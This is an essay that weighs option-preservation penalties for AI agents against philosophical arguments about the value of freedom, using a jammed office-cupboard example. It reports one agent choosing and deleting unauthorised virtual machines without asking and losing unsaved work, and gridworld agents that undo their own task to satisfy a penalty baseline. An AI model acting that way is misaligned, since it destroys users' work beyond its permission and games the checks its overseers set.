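# Does freedom matter in itself, and should AI penalties count the loss of options nobody would use?

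## The question: is it a harm to lose an option nobody would use?

An option-preservation penalty is a deduction from an artificial intelligence (AI) agent's reward for closing off options, meaning anything that a person or agent can do or bring about from their current situation. Such penalties come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many attempts comes to favour whatever brings the most reward. A deduction is easy to justify when somebody needs the lost option or may need it later, but much harder to justify when the option would have served no goal that anyone plausibly has.

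Political philosophers have a similar dispute about human freedom. Ian Carter holds that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things one is free to do. His critics reply that options matter only through their use. An engineer who writes an AI penalty takes a side, even unknowingly, because the formula either deducts something for the loss of an option nobody would use or it doesn't.

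### The vase in the way

The penalties exist to address a problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with a vase. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Going around the vase would take a little longer, and the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so a robot that is working correctly will probably knock it over.

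Deducting points for breaking the vase protects only the vase. A room holds many other things an agent could damage (Amodei and colleagues mention shorting out a socket and damaging the walls), and nobody can list them all in advance. The agent may wreck anything left off the list for even a tiny gain on its task. The side-effects problem is how to keep an agent from disturbing things its task doesn't require it to disturb, without relying on a complete list. Amodei and colleagues also argue that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room tends to reflect what people want, including someone's choice to put the vase there.

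The problem is no longer confined to toy examples. OpenAI's 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for the GPT-5.6 models describes a case from internal use. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The model could not find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working directories. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might also have been lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to a tendency to read instructions too permissively, treating anything not plainly forbidden as allowed.

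Newer models do this less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports deliberately tricky tests in realistic work applications, where every task could still be completed safely. Without instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes at a rate of 18.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 3.4%. For destructive actions, the rates were 2.9% and 0.0%. OpenAI trained the later model to take care over consequential actions, which is different from giving it an explicit formula for lost options. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the penalties belong to reinforcement learning, and that researchers on language-model agents have mostly raised the question when evaluating them. The formulas are still the best place to look for an answer about options nobody would use, because a formula has to assign them a number.

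### Penalty, baseline and weight

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of making an omelette to argue for a penalty rather than a ban. Under a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable, an agent could never break an egg, however large the reward for the omelette. With a penalty, the agent receives its task reward minus a deduction for its effect on the world. It will then break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the deduction, but it won't break the vase just to save a second or two, because the deduction exceeds that small gain.

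An option-preservation penalty measures an agent's effect by what the agent has made impossible or harder to bring about. Designs differ in what they count. Krakovna and colleagues count the states of the world that the agent can still reach, while *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) counts how well the agent could still do at a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals other than its task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach in a gridworld, a toy environment of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time, with a vase on the shortest path. An agent with only its task reward broke the vase in every episode. With an extra reward for keeping future tasks achievable, which is equivalent to a penalty for losing them, the agent took the longer path and never broke the vase. An approximation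 of the same method that needs less computation, meant for larger environments, still hit the vase about once in eight episodes.

To say that an option has become impossible, we need a baseline, which is a state of the world to compare against. The simplest baseline is the world as the agent first found it, but this causes problems when something other than the agent changes the world. In a gridworld sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built for the 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so agents whose penalty counted lost states or goals against that baseline took the dish off the belt.

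Most designers compare the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as the frequent choice in the side-effects literature. This baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. In the experiments, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each step with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its last action removes that incentive. Even then, "doing nothing" can be a poor description of a safe default. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive, and a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes.

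The other setting is the penalty weight, which multiplies the deduction before it is subtracted from the reward. With a weight near zero, the agent behaves like the vase-breaking robot, and a large weight can stop it from doing its job at all. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but also ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue anything else. At any weight above 1, the deduction for this was bigger than the reward, and the agent never finished. They suggest loosely interpreting the weight as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward may be. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues interpret it as the importance of future tasks relative to the present one, and they set it as high as they could while the agent still completed its task.

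A penalty that reduces harm can also make an agent less useful. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) includes a task in which the agent has to pick up batteries to keep a train running. Two penalties counted the pick-up as a side effect, so the agent managed the easier version of the task only when the penalty had a small weight, and never managed the harder version. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less.

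### Bare option loss

We can call the loss of an option *bare* if the option is best for no goal that anyone plausibly has or will have. Without the word "plausibly", no loss would be bare, because for any option we can imagine someone whose only goal is to take it. An option can also be useful without ever being the best choice, so its loss can be bare even if it has some use. A second staircase is no better than the first on an ordinary day, but it is the best way out when the first is on fire. People plausibly will want to leave a burning building, so the loss of the second staircase is not bare.

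AI researchers mostly defend option-preservation penalties by pointing to options that are unwanted today but may be wanted later. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other tasks afterwards in the same place, and a broken vase rules out any later task of putting flowers in it. Turner and colleagues worry that a factory robot with a mistaken reward may break expensive equipment before its designers notice and correct the reward. Since the robot has no information about the correct goal, it keeps many arbitrary goals achievable, which usually protects the correct one. Both rationales, as stated, depend on someone wanting the option later, so neither covers an option that nobody will ever want.

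The formulas distinguish less between options than their rationale does. The 2020 method treats every possible goal state as equally likely to be the next task, so a state that nobody will ever ask for counts as much as the flowers. The 2018 measure also weights every state equally, although Krakovna and colleagues note at the end that people often value the reachability of some states much more than that of others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. In one of the field's standard tests, a gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the way to the goal. An agent fails if it takes the short path, which pushes the box permanently into a corner, instead of the longer path, which leaves it movable. The environment doesn't specify what the box is for, so whether losing the ability to move it resembles the vase case or is close to a bare option loss depends on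 whether the reader imagines somebody needing the box later.

A clean test of whether losing an unused option is a harm needs an option that is harmless as well as useless. When a harmful option disappears, the benefit makes it hard to tell whether the loss by itself counted for anything. For example, Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water in among delicate electronic equipment. They would rather it left the bucket outside, even if it has no plan to pour the water, and most people would be glad for the robot to lose the option of drenching the electronics. Taking harmful options away can also go wrong. They point out that a naive penalty on a robot's influence could lead it to destroy a vase to get rid of the option of breaking it.

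### A cupboard in an office

A robot makes deliveries in an office. It can save time by taking a route that permanently jams the door of an empty cupboard. The longer route leaves every door working. If the robot takes the shortcut, the number of places it and the staff can enter falls from three (the library, the garden and the cupboard) to two.

The example also stipulates that the cupboard will stay empty and that some other place is better for every purpose anyone in the office has or plausibly will have. The jammed door is not a hazard or an eyesore, and no member of staff minds whether it opens. Readers tend to resist such examples by finding a use for the cupboard, such as hiding a birthday cake. But any plausible use turns the example back into a case where somebody may want the option later, and the reasons for a penalty in such cases are already familiar.

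The settings described above don't determine whether the jammed door is a loss at all. The baselines all give the same result for the office, because the door works in the world as the robot found it, in the world where the robot never moved, and in the world where it skipped the one step that jams the door. The weight only multiplies whatever loss the penalty has already registered. Existing penalties track what the agent can do rather than what people can do, but that doesn't matter here because the jammed door shuts everyone out.

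One answer is that losing the option is a harm, though a small one. The staff could go to three places and now they can go to two, so they have less freedom, even if nobody was ever going to open the cupboard. This answer leaves open whether freedom matters in itself, as a means to something else, or as part of some larger good. The other answer is that the loss counts for nothing, because everyone can still do everything they want or will want to do, exactly as well as before.

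The robot's behaviour depends on whether the penalty counts places or purposes. Suppose the short route, which jams the door, gives 0.1 more task reward than the long one. If the penalty counts places, losing one of three is a loss of one third, so the deduction is a third of the penalty's weight. Once the weight passes 0.3, the deduction exceeds the extra reward and the robot takes the long route. If the penalty counts only purposes, the deduction is zero, and the robot jams the door whatever the weight.

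When the penalty weight is below 0.3, both robots jam the door, so the disagreement makes no difference. But designers who follow the rule that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2020 would set the weight higher, raising it as far as they can while the agent still completes its task. In the office, the long route completes the task without closing anything off, so the rule sets no upper limit on the weight. A robot whose penalty counts the cupboard will then take the long route on every delivery to avoid jamming a door that nobody was going to open.

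## Intrinsic, instrumental and non-specific value

Anyone who counts the jammed cupboard as a harm should be able to explain what kind of value the staff have lost. Philosophers draw two distinctions about the value of freedom, which are easy to confuse. The first is whether freedom is valuable for its own sake, for what it leads to, or as part of some larger good. The second is whether its value depends on which things a person is free to do. The difference matters for AI penalties because someone who thinks freedom is valuable only as a means to other things can still have a good reason to count options that look useless.

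### Whether the staff lost any freedom

Philosophers who think of freedom as the absence of obstacles from other people (negative freedom) define it by what a person might want to do, whether or not they actually want it. By that definition, the staff lost some freedom even though nobody wanted to go into the cupboard. They would have lost none if being free meant only that nothing stops you from doing what you want. But then people could make themselves freer by wanting less, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) points out, and a slave who had come to want nothing beyond a slave's life would be perfectly free.

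Carter (2007) gives a very similar example to the cupboard one in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*. The Australian government fences off the entire outback, so a resident of Milan can no longer go there. On Carter's account, the resident is unfree to enter the outback even if they never planned a visit.

Carter sets two conditions for an obstacle to take away a freedom. First, it has to make the action impossible, not just difficult. I am unfree to enter a garden if my neighbour builds a three-metre wall that I can't climb, but still free if the wall is two metres high and I could get over it with a huge effort. Second, the obstacle has to come from people, although they needn't have intended it. The jammed door meets the first condition and presumably the second, since people set the robot to work. If damp had swollen the door shut, Carter wouldn't call the staff unfree to enter.

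So on this view the staff did lose a freedom. Whether that was bad for them is a separate matter.

### Two ways of dividing up the value of freedom

Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, apart from what it leads to. It has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and constitutive value if it is good as part of a larger good. A train ticket is a means to a holiday, while swimming in the sea is part of the holiday.

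Philosophers usually have autonomy in mind as the larger good that freedom serves, meaning a life of one's own making. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) describes Lawrence Crocker's view that autonomy requires freedom but isn't caused by it. Crocker's examples of autonomous behaviour include holding to a principle and making a sacrifice. Someone who cannot break a principle isn't holding to it, so being free to break it is part of holding to it.

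Carter's own distinction is between specific and non-specific value. The specific value of a freedom is its value as the freedom to do some particular thing, such as practising a religion or crossing the street (both examples are from Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*). Its non-specific value, which Matthew Kramer calls content-independent value, is the value it has simply as freedom, whatever it allows a person to do. The same freedom can have both. We might value the freedom to worship because worship is important, and also because it is one more thing that people can do.

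The two distinctions give six combinations. Each entry in the table is a position that somebody could hold.

| | Specific value | Non-specific value |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | Being free to worship is good in itself because of what worship is, even for someone who never prays. | Being free to do more things is good in itself, whatever the things are. |
| **Instrumental** | Being free to use the second staircase gets people out of a fire. | Having many options helps people who can't predict what they will want. |
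| **Constitutive** | Being free to choose whom to marry is part of an autonomous life. | Having plenty of options to take up or turn down, whatever they are, is part of an autonomous life. |

A sceptic can also reject the whole table. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* defends the view that freedom enables people to perform valuable actions but adds no value of its own.

Non-specific value is easily confused with intrinsic value. Cote notes in the first chapter that something can have non-specific value without having intrinsic value, but in the introduction he describes the non-specific value of freedom as the value it has in itself.

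The cupboard has none of the specific kinds of value. Losing it deprives nobody of a means they need. It would also be odd to think that access to this particular cupboard is good in itself, or that an autonomous life includes it. If the loss matters, it matters because the staff have less freedom as such. Someone who thinks freedom as such has intrinsic value will therefore say the staff are slightly worse off.

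The constitutive version depends on how much choice an autonomous life requires. Joseph Raz, whom Cote also discusses, argues that such a life requires at least an adequate range of options. If an adequate range is enough, the staff may have one with or without a third place to go.

### Valuable only as a means, whatever the option

The instrumental version is the most important one for AI penalties. Cote uses the example of money, which is surely only a means, yet we can value having more of it before we have any idea what we will spend it on. Carter argues that freedom can work the same way whenever we don't know what end it will serve. If freedom is the best means to social progress but nobody knows what progress will consist of, then nobody can pick out the particular freedoms that will contribute to it. Our ignorance may even be what makes freedom the best means, because free people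 can experiment, compare ideas and learn from mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a person who can't predict their own future desires and beliefs.

Carter sees a parallel in how politicians treat power. According to Stoppino, whose classification of power Carter adopts, politicians try to get many people to conform to their wishes over a long time, and not only on the current issue. They pursue this conformity as if it were an end in itself, but they may want it only because it will serve whatever goals they turn out to have.

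A simple calculation (not Carter's) shows how this can lead to counting options. Suppose an office has ten empty cupboards. One day the staff will need a particular one for something worth 50 points to them, and no other will do, but nobody can tell in advance which one it will be. Jamming one door gives the staff a one in ten chance of losing 50 points, so the expected loss is 5 points. Jamming three doors raises it to 15. A designer who cares only about the use of options, and not about freedom in itself, should therefore deduct 5 points for every jammed door, which amounts to counting the options lost.

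Now suppose somebody finds out that the staff will need the fourth cupboard. The same designer should deduct 50 points for jamming that door and nothing for jamming any of the others. A designer who thinks freedom is good in itself would still deduct something for the other nine. The two designers could use the same penalty until they learn which options are useless.

Someone who denies that freedom has intrinsic value can therefore still support counting options as such. In the original office example, we know the cupboard is useless, so we have no instrumental reason to protect its door. But a designer has to write the penalty before the robot arrives in any particular office, and usually can't tell which doors are useless. A sensible formula could therefore make a mistaken deduction for the cupboard in this office.

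The argument depends on the designer not knowing which options are more likely to be useful. In the calculation, every cupboard had the same chance of being needed, which resembles the assumption Krakovna and colleagues made in 2020 about future tasks. A designer who cares only about use, and knows that people use staircases more than empty cupboards, should deduct more for blocking a staircase. The instrumental argument for treating all options alike therefore weakens as we learn more about what people will need.

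### Overall freedom and how to measure it

To say that the staff have less freedom as such, we need some idea of how much they had before. Carter distinguishes specific freedoms, such as my freedom to leave this room in ten minutes, from overall freedom, which is how much freedom a person has in total. Carter (1999) begins with what people assume when they claim that everyone is entitled to a measure of freedom, and then asks whether anyone can measure freedom.

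Carter (2021), in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, explains that if freedom matters only because of the particular things it allows people to do, we can value those freedoms one by one and never need a total. But if freedom also matters as such, part of the value of a set of freedoms depends on how much freedom the set contains. We then need a measure of that amount that doesn't depend on how worthwhile each option is.

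To see why not, suppose we score the places in the office by how good they are to visit. The library gets 6, the garden 4 and the cupboard 0, so the total is 10 both before and after the cupboard door jams. This number measures the quality of the options, and it would be the same whether the staff had no useless cupboards or a hundred. Carter agrees with Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka that talk of overall freedom is redundant if we measure it this way, but he thinks they were wrong to consider only measures of this sort. He still finds quality scores useful, because the value of particular options matters too. But he objects to calling them measures of freedom, because that obscures how much freedom people have.

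Carter starts from a formula proposed by Hillel Steiner. As Cote presents it, a person's degree of freedom is

F / (F + U)

where F is the number of actions that nobody prevents the person from performing and U is the number that somebody does prevent. If we treat visiting each place as one action, the staff begin with 3/3 and end with 2/3. They have lost a third of their freedom, the same fraction that the penalty in the office example used.

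Carter's measure counts the combinations of actions open to a person as well as the single actions. Someone who can do only one of three things has three courses of action, while someone who can do them in any combination has seven. Carter uses this to explain what a bandit takes away by saying "your money or your life". The victim can still keep the money or walk away, but can't do both.

If we count combinations of places in the office example, the staff start with seven (leaving out the choice to go nowhere). After the door jams, they have three: the library, the garden, or both. They have lost four sevenths of their combinations, compared with a third of their places. If the penalty counts combinations, the robot would give up the shortcut at any penalty weight above 0.175, instead of 0.3.

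Carter also counts how much space and time an action and its foreseeable consequences take up. Cote illustrates this with someone who can start an avalanche by clapping. Being able to clap gives that person more freedom than it gives anyone else, because the effects cover a larger area. On this approach, an empty cupboard would presumably count for much less than the garden because there is so little room to do anything in it, not because it is useless.

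The non-specific value of freedom may depend on the number of options or on their variety. Garnett discusses a well-known example in which one person can travel by blue car or red car and another by blue car or train. Both have two options, but the second person seems to have more freedom of choice. We have reason to keep options we don't currently value partly because our judgement may be wrong, and if we are wrong about the blue car, a train is better insurance than a red car. Garnett still defends a pure count of options as one part of the measure, alongside the specific value of particular freedoms.

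Variety matters a lot in the ten-cupboard example, where the calculation assumed that only one cupboard would do. If any of them would do, the robot could jam nine and the staff would lose nothing, but jamming the tenth would lose them all 50 points. Deducting 5 points per door would then be far too much for the first nine and far too little for the last.

### Value-free and value-neutral measures

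Carter used to call his measure of freedom value-neutral but now prefers "value-free". A measure is value-free if its definition contains no ethically evaluative terms, such as "worthwhile". It is value-neutral if it doesn't imply that any one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others. Unlike value-freeness, neutrality comes in degrees, because a measure can be neutral between a few positions or many.

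A measure can avoid evaluative terms and still favour some views of how to live over others. Measuring access to a building by floor area, for example, favours the view that a good life means roaming widely over the view that it means sitting in a small room with a book. A measure can also use evaluative terms without favouring any reasonable view over another, as it can when it counts every option that is worthwhile on at least one of those views.

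A value-free measure of what the staff can do will register the jammed cupboard door, since whether a door opens has nothing to do with ethics. A value-neutral measure can ignore it. No goal that anyone plausibly has depends on the cupboard, so a penalty that gives it no weight doesn't favour one person's goals over another's. A designer who wants to protect the cupboard therefore needs a reason other than avoiding taking sides between people, such as the belief that freedom matters as such.

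Robert Sugden objects that we can't measure freedom neutrally, because any way of counting actions reflects some evaluative perspective. In the office, someone has to decide whether to count rooms, doors or shelves. Carter replies by introducing another property, value-independence, which a definition has if we can justify it without appealing to ethical considerations. He accepts that, as Sugden's objection suggests, there may be no value-independent measure of action. But we can have ethical reasons for choosing a measure whose definition contains no ethical terms.

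This answers the objection that a value-free measure is impossible, but an engineer still has to choose between several value-free measures. The cupboard accounted for a third of the staff's freedom when we counted places and four sevenths when we counted combinations, and it would account for much less if we measured floor area.

### Promoting freedom and respecting it

We can also respond to the value of freedom in more than one way. If we think of freedom as a good, like health, we have a reason to promote it, which means bringing about more of it. If we think of it as something people are owed because they are agents who set their own purposes, we have a reason to respect it, which means not interfering with them. Cote describes philosophical traditions that take this second approach and derive rights against interference from duties of respect. Either approach can be specific and cover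 only certain important freedoms, such as freedom of speech, or non-specific and cover any freedom at all, including the one in the cupboard example.

A penalty designed to promote freedom would depend on how much freedom people have once the robot has finished. If the robot jammed one useless cupboard shut and unjammed another just like it, the two effects would cancel out and the robot would lose no points. The designer would also have a reason to reward the robot for increasing people's options, so the robot might start opening doors nobody had asked it to open.

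A penalty that respects freedom would deduct points for doors the robot itself jams. Opening another door wouldn't make up for it, and the robot would have no duty to free doors that were already stuck. This fits the usual baseline, in which the robot does nothing. However, both approaches concern people's options, so a penalty that tracks only what the robot can do would be at best a rough substitute.

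If other reasons can outweigh the reason to respect freedom, a penalty is a natural way to represent it. Some philosophers hold that rights have absolute priority over other considerations, which would call for a ban instead. Cote argues that this position can't be coherently extended to situations of uncertainty without undermining its own motivation, and prefers to weigh respect for rights against people's welfare. For example, almost any route a delivery robot takes has some small chance of blocking somebody's way, so an absolute ban on taking that chance would leave the robot unable to move.

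Permission also plausibly matters more on the respect view than on the promotion view. If the staff give the robot permission to jam the cupboard, they will still have fewer options afterwards, but the robot won't have overridden anyone. The staff in the office don't mind about the door, but they never agreed to it, because the robot never asked. On the respect view, that could be a reason for a small deduction even though nobody will ever miss the cupboard, and the robot could avoid the deduction by asking first.

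## Arguments that freedom matters as such

Respect is one of several reasons philosophers give for valuing freedom regardless of what it allows people to do. Garnett lists five reasons that liberals commonly appeal to. The first is that our judgements of value may be mistaken. The second is that even our true judgements don't amount to knowledge unless people can challenge them in practice. The third is that everyone benefits from the discoveries others make by living differently. The fourth is that acting on one's own judgement is part of a flourishing life. The fifth is that nobody may demand that others submit to force for reasons they reasonably reject.

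Carter thinks liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard of evaluation, meaning they don't define it in terms of another good, such as wellbeing. But an argument can support treating freedom that way without showing that every freedom matters. Similarly, a reader can have good reason to want a large library and still lose nothing when one unreadable book goes missing. To show that the staff are worse off without the cupboard, an argument has to apply to each option, including the useless ones.

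### Fallibility

The fallibility argument goes back to the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill, and Carter uses a version of it. The argument has four steps.

1. People are sometimes wrong about which options are worthless.
2. When they are wrong and close the option, somebody loses something valuable.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which of these judgements are the mistaken ones.
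4. So we have a reason to keep options open even when they look worthless.

An option we wrongly think worthless could turn out to be harmful as easily as useful. The usual reason for keeping it is that people can ignore a bad option but can't take a good one that has gone, though some bad options are hard to ignore. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, discusses "enticing" options, which people tend to take up once they are available. His extreme case is the song of the Sirens, which nobody who hears it can resist. Adding an enticing option can make a person less able to live as they had planned. An empty cupboard doesn't entice anyone, so in the office the possibility of error does favour keeping the door working.

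The third step is the weakest. Matthew Kramer agrees with Carter that freedom has value whatever its content, and that human error is part of the reason. But in a passage that Garnett quotes, he adds that people's judgements about particular freedoms very often prove correct, so we shouldn't conclude that nobody can reasonably make them. We also have some idea of which judgements are unreliable. A government that bans a religion as worthless relies on a judgement that the believers reject and that would be very hard to settle. The judgement that nobody will need an empty cupboard is only a prediction about an office, and the staff all agree with it.

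A defender can reply that people are often confident even when they are wrong, and that small risks add up when somebody closes many options. If people are right 999 times out of 1,000 when they call a door useless, robots that jam 10,000 such doors will still shut about ten that somebody needed. This is a good reply, and it supports a general rule against jamming doors that look useless.

However, as with the ten cupboards, we no longer have this reason to protect a particular option once we know it is useless. The argument from fallibility therefore supports the claim that we can rarely be sure a loss is bare, but not the claim that bare losses matter.

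Fallibility is also a reason to value the variety of options over their number, as the red car and train example suggested. Garnett imagines choosing a can from a fridge that holds 50 identical cans of Coke, or from one that holds 500. He thinks any preference for the fuller fridge is minimal at best, and that even this could come from the slightly greater variety in where the cans are.

Mill's point about knowledge seems more promising for the cupboard, because it applies even when our judgement is true. While the door works, anyone who doubts that the cupboard is useless can go in and try to find a use for it. After the robot jams the door, the belief is still true, but nobody can test it that way. Losing this kind of test matters a great deal for beliefs about how to live, which may have no good test except for some people to live differently. It matters much less for the cupboard, because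 the staff could test the same belief in another empty cupboard and nobody is interested in the answer.

### Discovery

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and political philosopher, developed the argument from progress in *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education and taken from his book *The Constitution of Liberty*. He starts from how little each of us knows about what our welfare depends on. New tools and habits often arise by accident, when someone with particular skills meets circumstances that suit those skills. Nobody can predict who that person will be or which freedoms they will need. If we allow only freedoms we already know will do good, we'll miss developments nobody foresaw. Hayek concludes that we should also grant freedoms whose benefits we can't foresee, even though people will use some of them badly.

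Hayek thinks that the importance of a freedom has nothing to do with how many people want to use it. A freedom that one person in a million uses may do more for society than one that everybody uses. Most of the benefit goes to people who never use the freedom themselves, and since we don't know who will use it, the only way to guarantee that person has it is to give it to everyone. He even suggests that the freedom to take an opportunity is more precious when the opportunity is less likely to arise, because missing a nearly unique experience is more serious. He considers freedom in humble matters as important as freedom of thought, because new ideas come from people doing practical things in new circumstances as well as from activities such as research. His argument therefore applies even to something as ordinary as an office cupboard.

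The argument is weakest where it moves from options that people will rarely use to options that they will never use. A very rare use may be extremely valuable, but nobody benefits unless it eventually happens. Hayek accepts that the case for freedom would largely disappear if we knew how people would use it, and in the office example we do know, by stipulation.

A blog post on Econlib (2017) argues that Hayek overstates his point here, and that there would be a strong case for freedom even if we all knew our future wants and exactly how we would use our freedom. This seems right, because even when people know exactly what they want, others can still stop them from getting it. But that is a reason to protect the freedoms people will use, so it doesn't explain why an option nobody would use, like the cupboard, matters.

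Hayek could give a better reply. Whether a loss is bare depends on which goals are plausible, and he would ask who decides that. He thinks people's aims are as open to change as their methods. New aims begin with a few individuals and sometimes spread to most people, and we often don't know what the next generation will find good or beautiful. Any list of plausible goals depends on what people can imagine today, and it may well leave out the options that lead to discoveries.

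Hayek also imagines a civilisation that permits only what looks worthwhile given accepted knowledge. Its members might eventually predict the results of everything they did, and they would then stop learning because no result would surprise them. A designer whose penalty protects only options that serve a plausible goal would apply the same kind of filter.

The discovery argument is a serious objection to robots closing off whatever looks useless all over the world, but it has much less force against closing off one cupboard. Hayek says it is more important that somebody can try a given thing than that everyone can do the same things, and people can still try empty cupboards in other buildings. Garnett's example of marriage also suggests that discovery depends on variety. A state that permits only heterosexual marriage, but prints the licence in many fonts, gives couples many options and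 very little chance to learn from other ways of living. The discovery argument therefore gives us a reason to protect different kinds of activity that have some chance of leading to discoveries, but only a weak reason to protect every instance of each kind.

### An adequate range of options

The arguments from fallibility and discovery both treat options as valuable because somebody might use them. Philosophers who think freedom is part of an autonomous life can say that options matter even if nobody takes them. They argue that living autonomously is part of living well and requires options, so having options is also part of living well.

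Wall discusses Joseph Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he now has only trivial options, so he can't lead his life on his own terms. The example leaves open whether the man's problem is a lack of options or just a miserable life, so Wall adds a case without the misery. In this case, a person already has the life they want and would get whatever they chose if they had a choice, but they have few or no significant options. If we think this person is missing something, namely control over their own life, then options can matter apart from the results they bring.

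It is much harder to say which options an autonomous life requires. Raz proposes that people must have options that let them exercise, throughout their lives, all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to exercise. Their options must also let them decline to develop any of these capacities. He mentions the drives to move around, stimulate our senses, engage our imagination and affection, and occupy our minds. The staff can do these things just as well after the door jams, so their range of options is still adequate by this test.

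Wall's reply to this is the best one: an adequate range of options needn't be the best range. If Henry already has an adequate range, we still have a reason to give him another option that would interest him. So the staff may have lost something even though they still have enough options.

But the reply works because the extra option would interest Henry. Wall rejects the maxim that more options are always better, partly because some options are enticing and partly because people have an interest in being able to close off some of their own future options, as they do when they marry. He thinks the quality of the options also matters, which includes how well they suit a person's outlook and how worthwhile they really are. The cupboard is a poor option in both respects, since nobody in the office cares about it and it is useless for anything they might care about.

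Another of Wall's examples shows how much autonomy can depend on particular options. A man has organised his life around family farming, and then market pressures drive family farms out of business. He has lost only one occupation out of a great many, but he may no longer be able to live the life he has chosen, and after so many years he may not be able to start another. Wall calls such options "vital", and they differ from person to person. Autonomy therefore gives us strong reasons to protect particular freedoms and to maintain a good range of others, but it doesn't follow that we should mind whenever an option disappears.

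### Being able to say no

Thomas Hurka, in "Why Value Autonomy?", argues that even clearly inferior options have value. He regards agency as an ideal that consists in making a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. The more fully we realise this ideal, the better, and having more options lets us realise it more fully. Someone who chooses the best of ten options is responsible for rejecting the other nine, while someone who has only the best option isn't, even though both end up with the same option. Gustafsson (2020) explains this view and argues against it in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*.

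This does apply to the cupboard. While the door works, a worker who goes to the library also makes it true that she doesn't spend the afternoon in the cupboard. Once the door jams, staying out of the cupboard is no longer her doing. She then determines one fact fewer, even if nobody would ever have wanted to go in.

Hurka's argument depends on how many things a person can turn down, not just on whether she can refuse. Kramer argues that anyone who is free to do something is also free not to do it, so even a worker with only one place to go could refuse by staying at her desk.

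Gustafsson replies with an example about pay. An employer lets an employee keep her present salary or choose any lower one, and puts no pressure on her to take less. This gives her many more options to reject, but it is implausible that they have any intrinsic value, since it would be irrational for her to take any of them. Hurka considers the related objection that trivial options, which have no bearing on the goals that structure days or years of a person's life, don't seem to add valuable agency. But as Gustafsson points out, a large pay cut would greatly affect her life, so we can't dismiss the example by calling the options trivial. The cupboard example is even harder for Hurka to answer, because that option is both inferior and trivial.

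Gustafsson also uses insurance policies to make a more general argument, which we can adapt to the office. Suppose the staff have one library, and then two more open that differ from it only in ways that it would be irrational to care about. He argues that these near-copies don't make the staff's freedom of choice any more valuable. Now suppose somebody gradually strips the two new libraries until they are empty cupboards. Surely a set of options can't become more valuable to have when the options get worse and their number stays the same. So the staff's freedom of choice would be no more valuable with a library and two empty cupboards than with the library alone.

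Someone who agrees with Hurka can reject the first step, because turning down a copy is still turning something down. That is consistent, but a person who takes a can from Garnett's fuller fridge turns down 499 others, compared with 49 at the other fridge, and it is hard to believe that this makes her a better example of agency. Another response is that the cupboards might add variety, which the copies didn't. Gustafsson thinks that an option adds variety only if it has some relevant feature that the other options lack. A cupboard is emptier than the library, but nobody in the office has a reason to care about that difference.

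Sometimes a rejected option is clearly part of what a person did. If a woman turns down a better-paid job abroad to stay near her father, we can't fully describe what she did without mentioning the job. The job belongs in the description because she had a reason to take it. But nobody would describe an afternoon in the library as turning down the cupboard. Hurka could still insist that refusing the cupboard adds a very small amount of value, and no example will prove him wrong if the amount is small enough. But we have little reason to believe this unless we already find his ideal of agency attractive in its most general form.

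### Respect and accidents

On the views so far, the staff have a complaint about losing the cupboard only if the loss leaves them with less of something good. An argument from respect doesn't require this. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen contrasts a morality of humanity, which is about promoting others' welfare, with a morality of respect, which limits how we may treat rational agents because they have the authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. Philosophers often apply this idea to paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, many think people's autonomy is what ought to prevent such interference. For example, many people think a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining treatment even when the treatment would clearly be better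 for her.

The argument starts from people's authority over their own lives. Someone who closes off an option on another person's behalf substitutes their own judgement for that person's, and so treats the person as unfit to judge. This is objectionable even if the person would never have taken the option. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of work on autonomy, discusses a case in which parents violate a person's autonomy by treating her as if she couldn't adequately examine her own desires, even though they haven't prevented her from doing so.

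This reasoning can apply to a useless option. If a manager locks the empty cupboard because he doesn't trust the staff to stay out of it, he insults them even though they never wanted to go in. The insult may be worse because the cupboard is useless, since he evidently thinks they would be tempted by something that wouldn't tempt any sensible adult.

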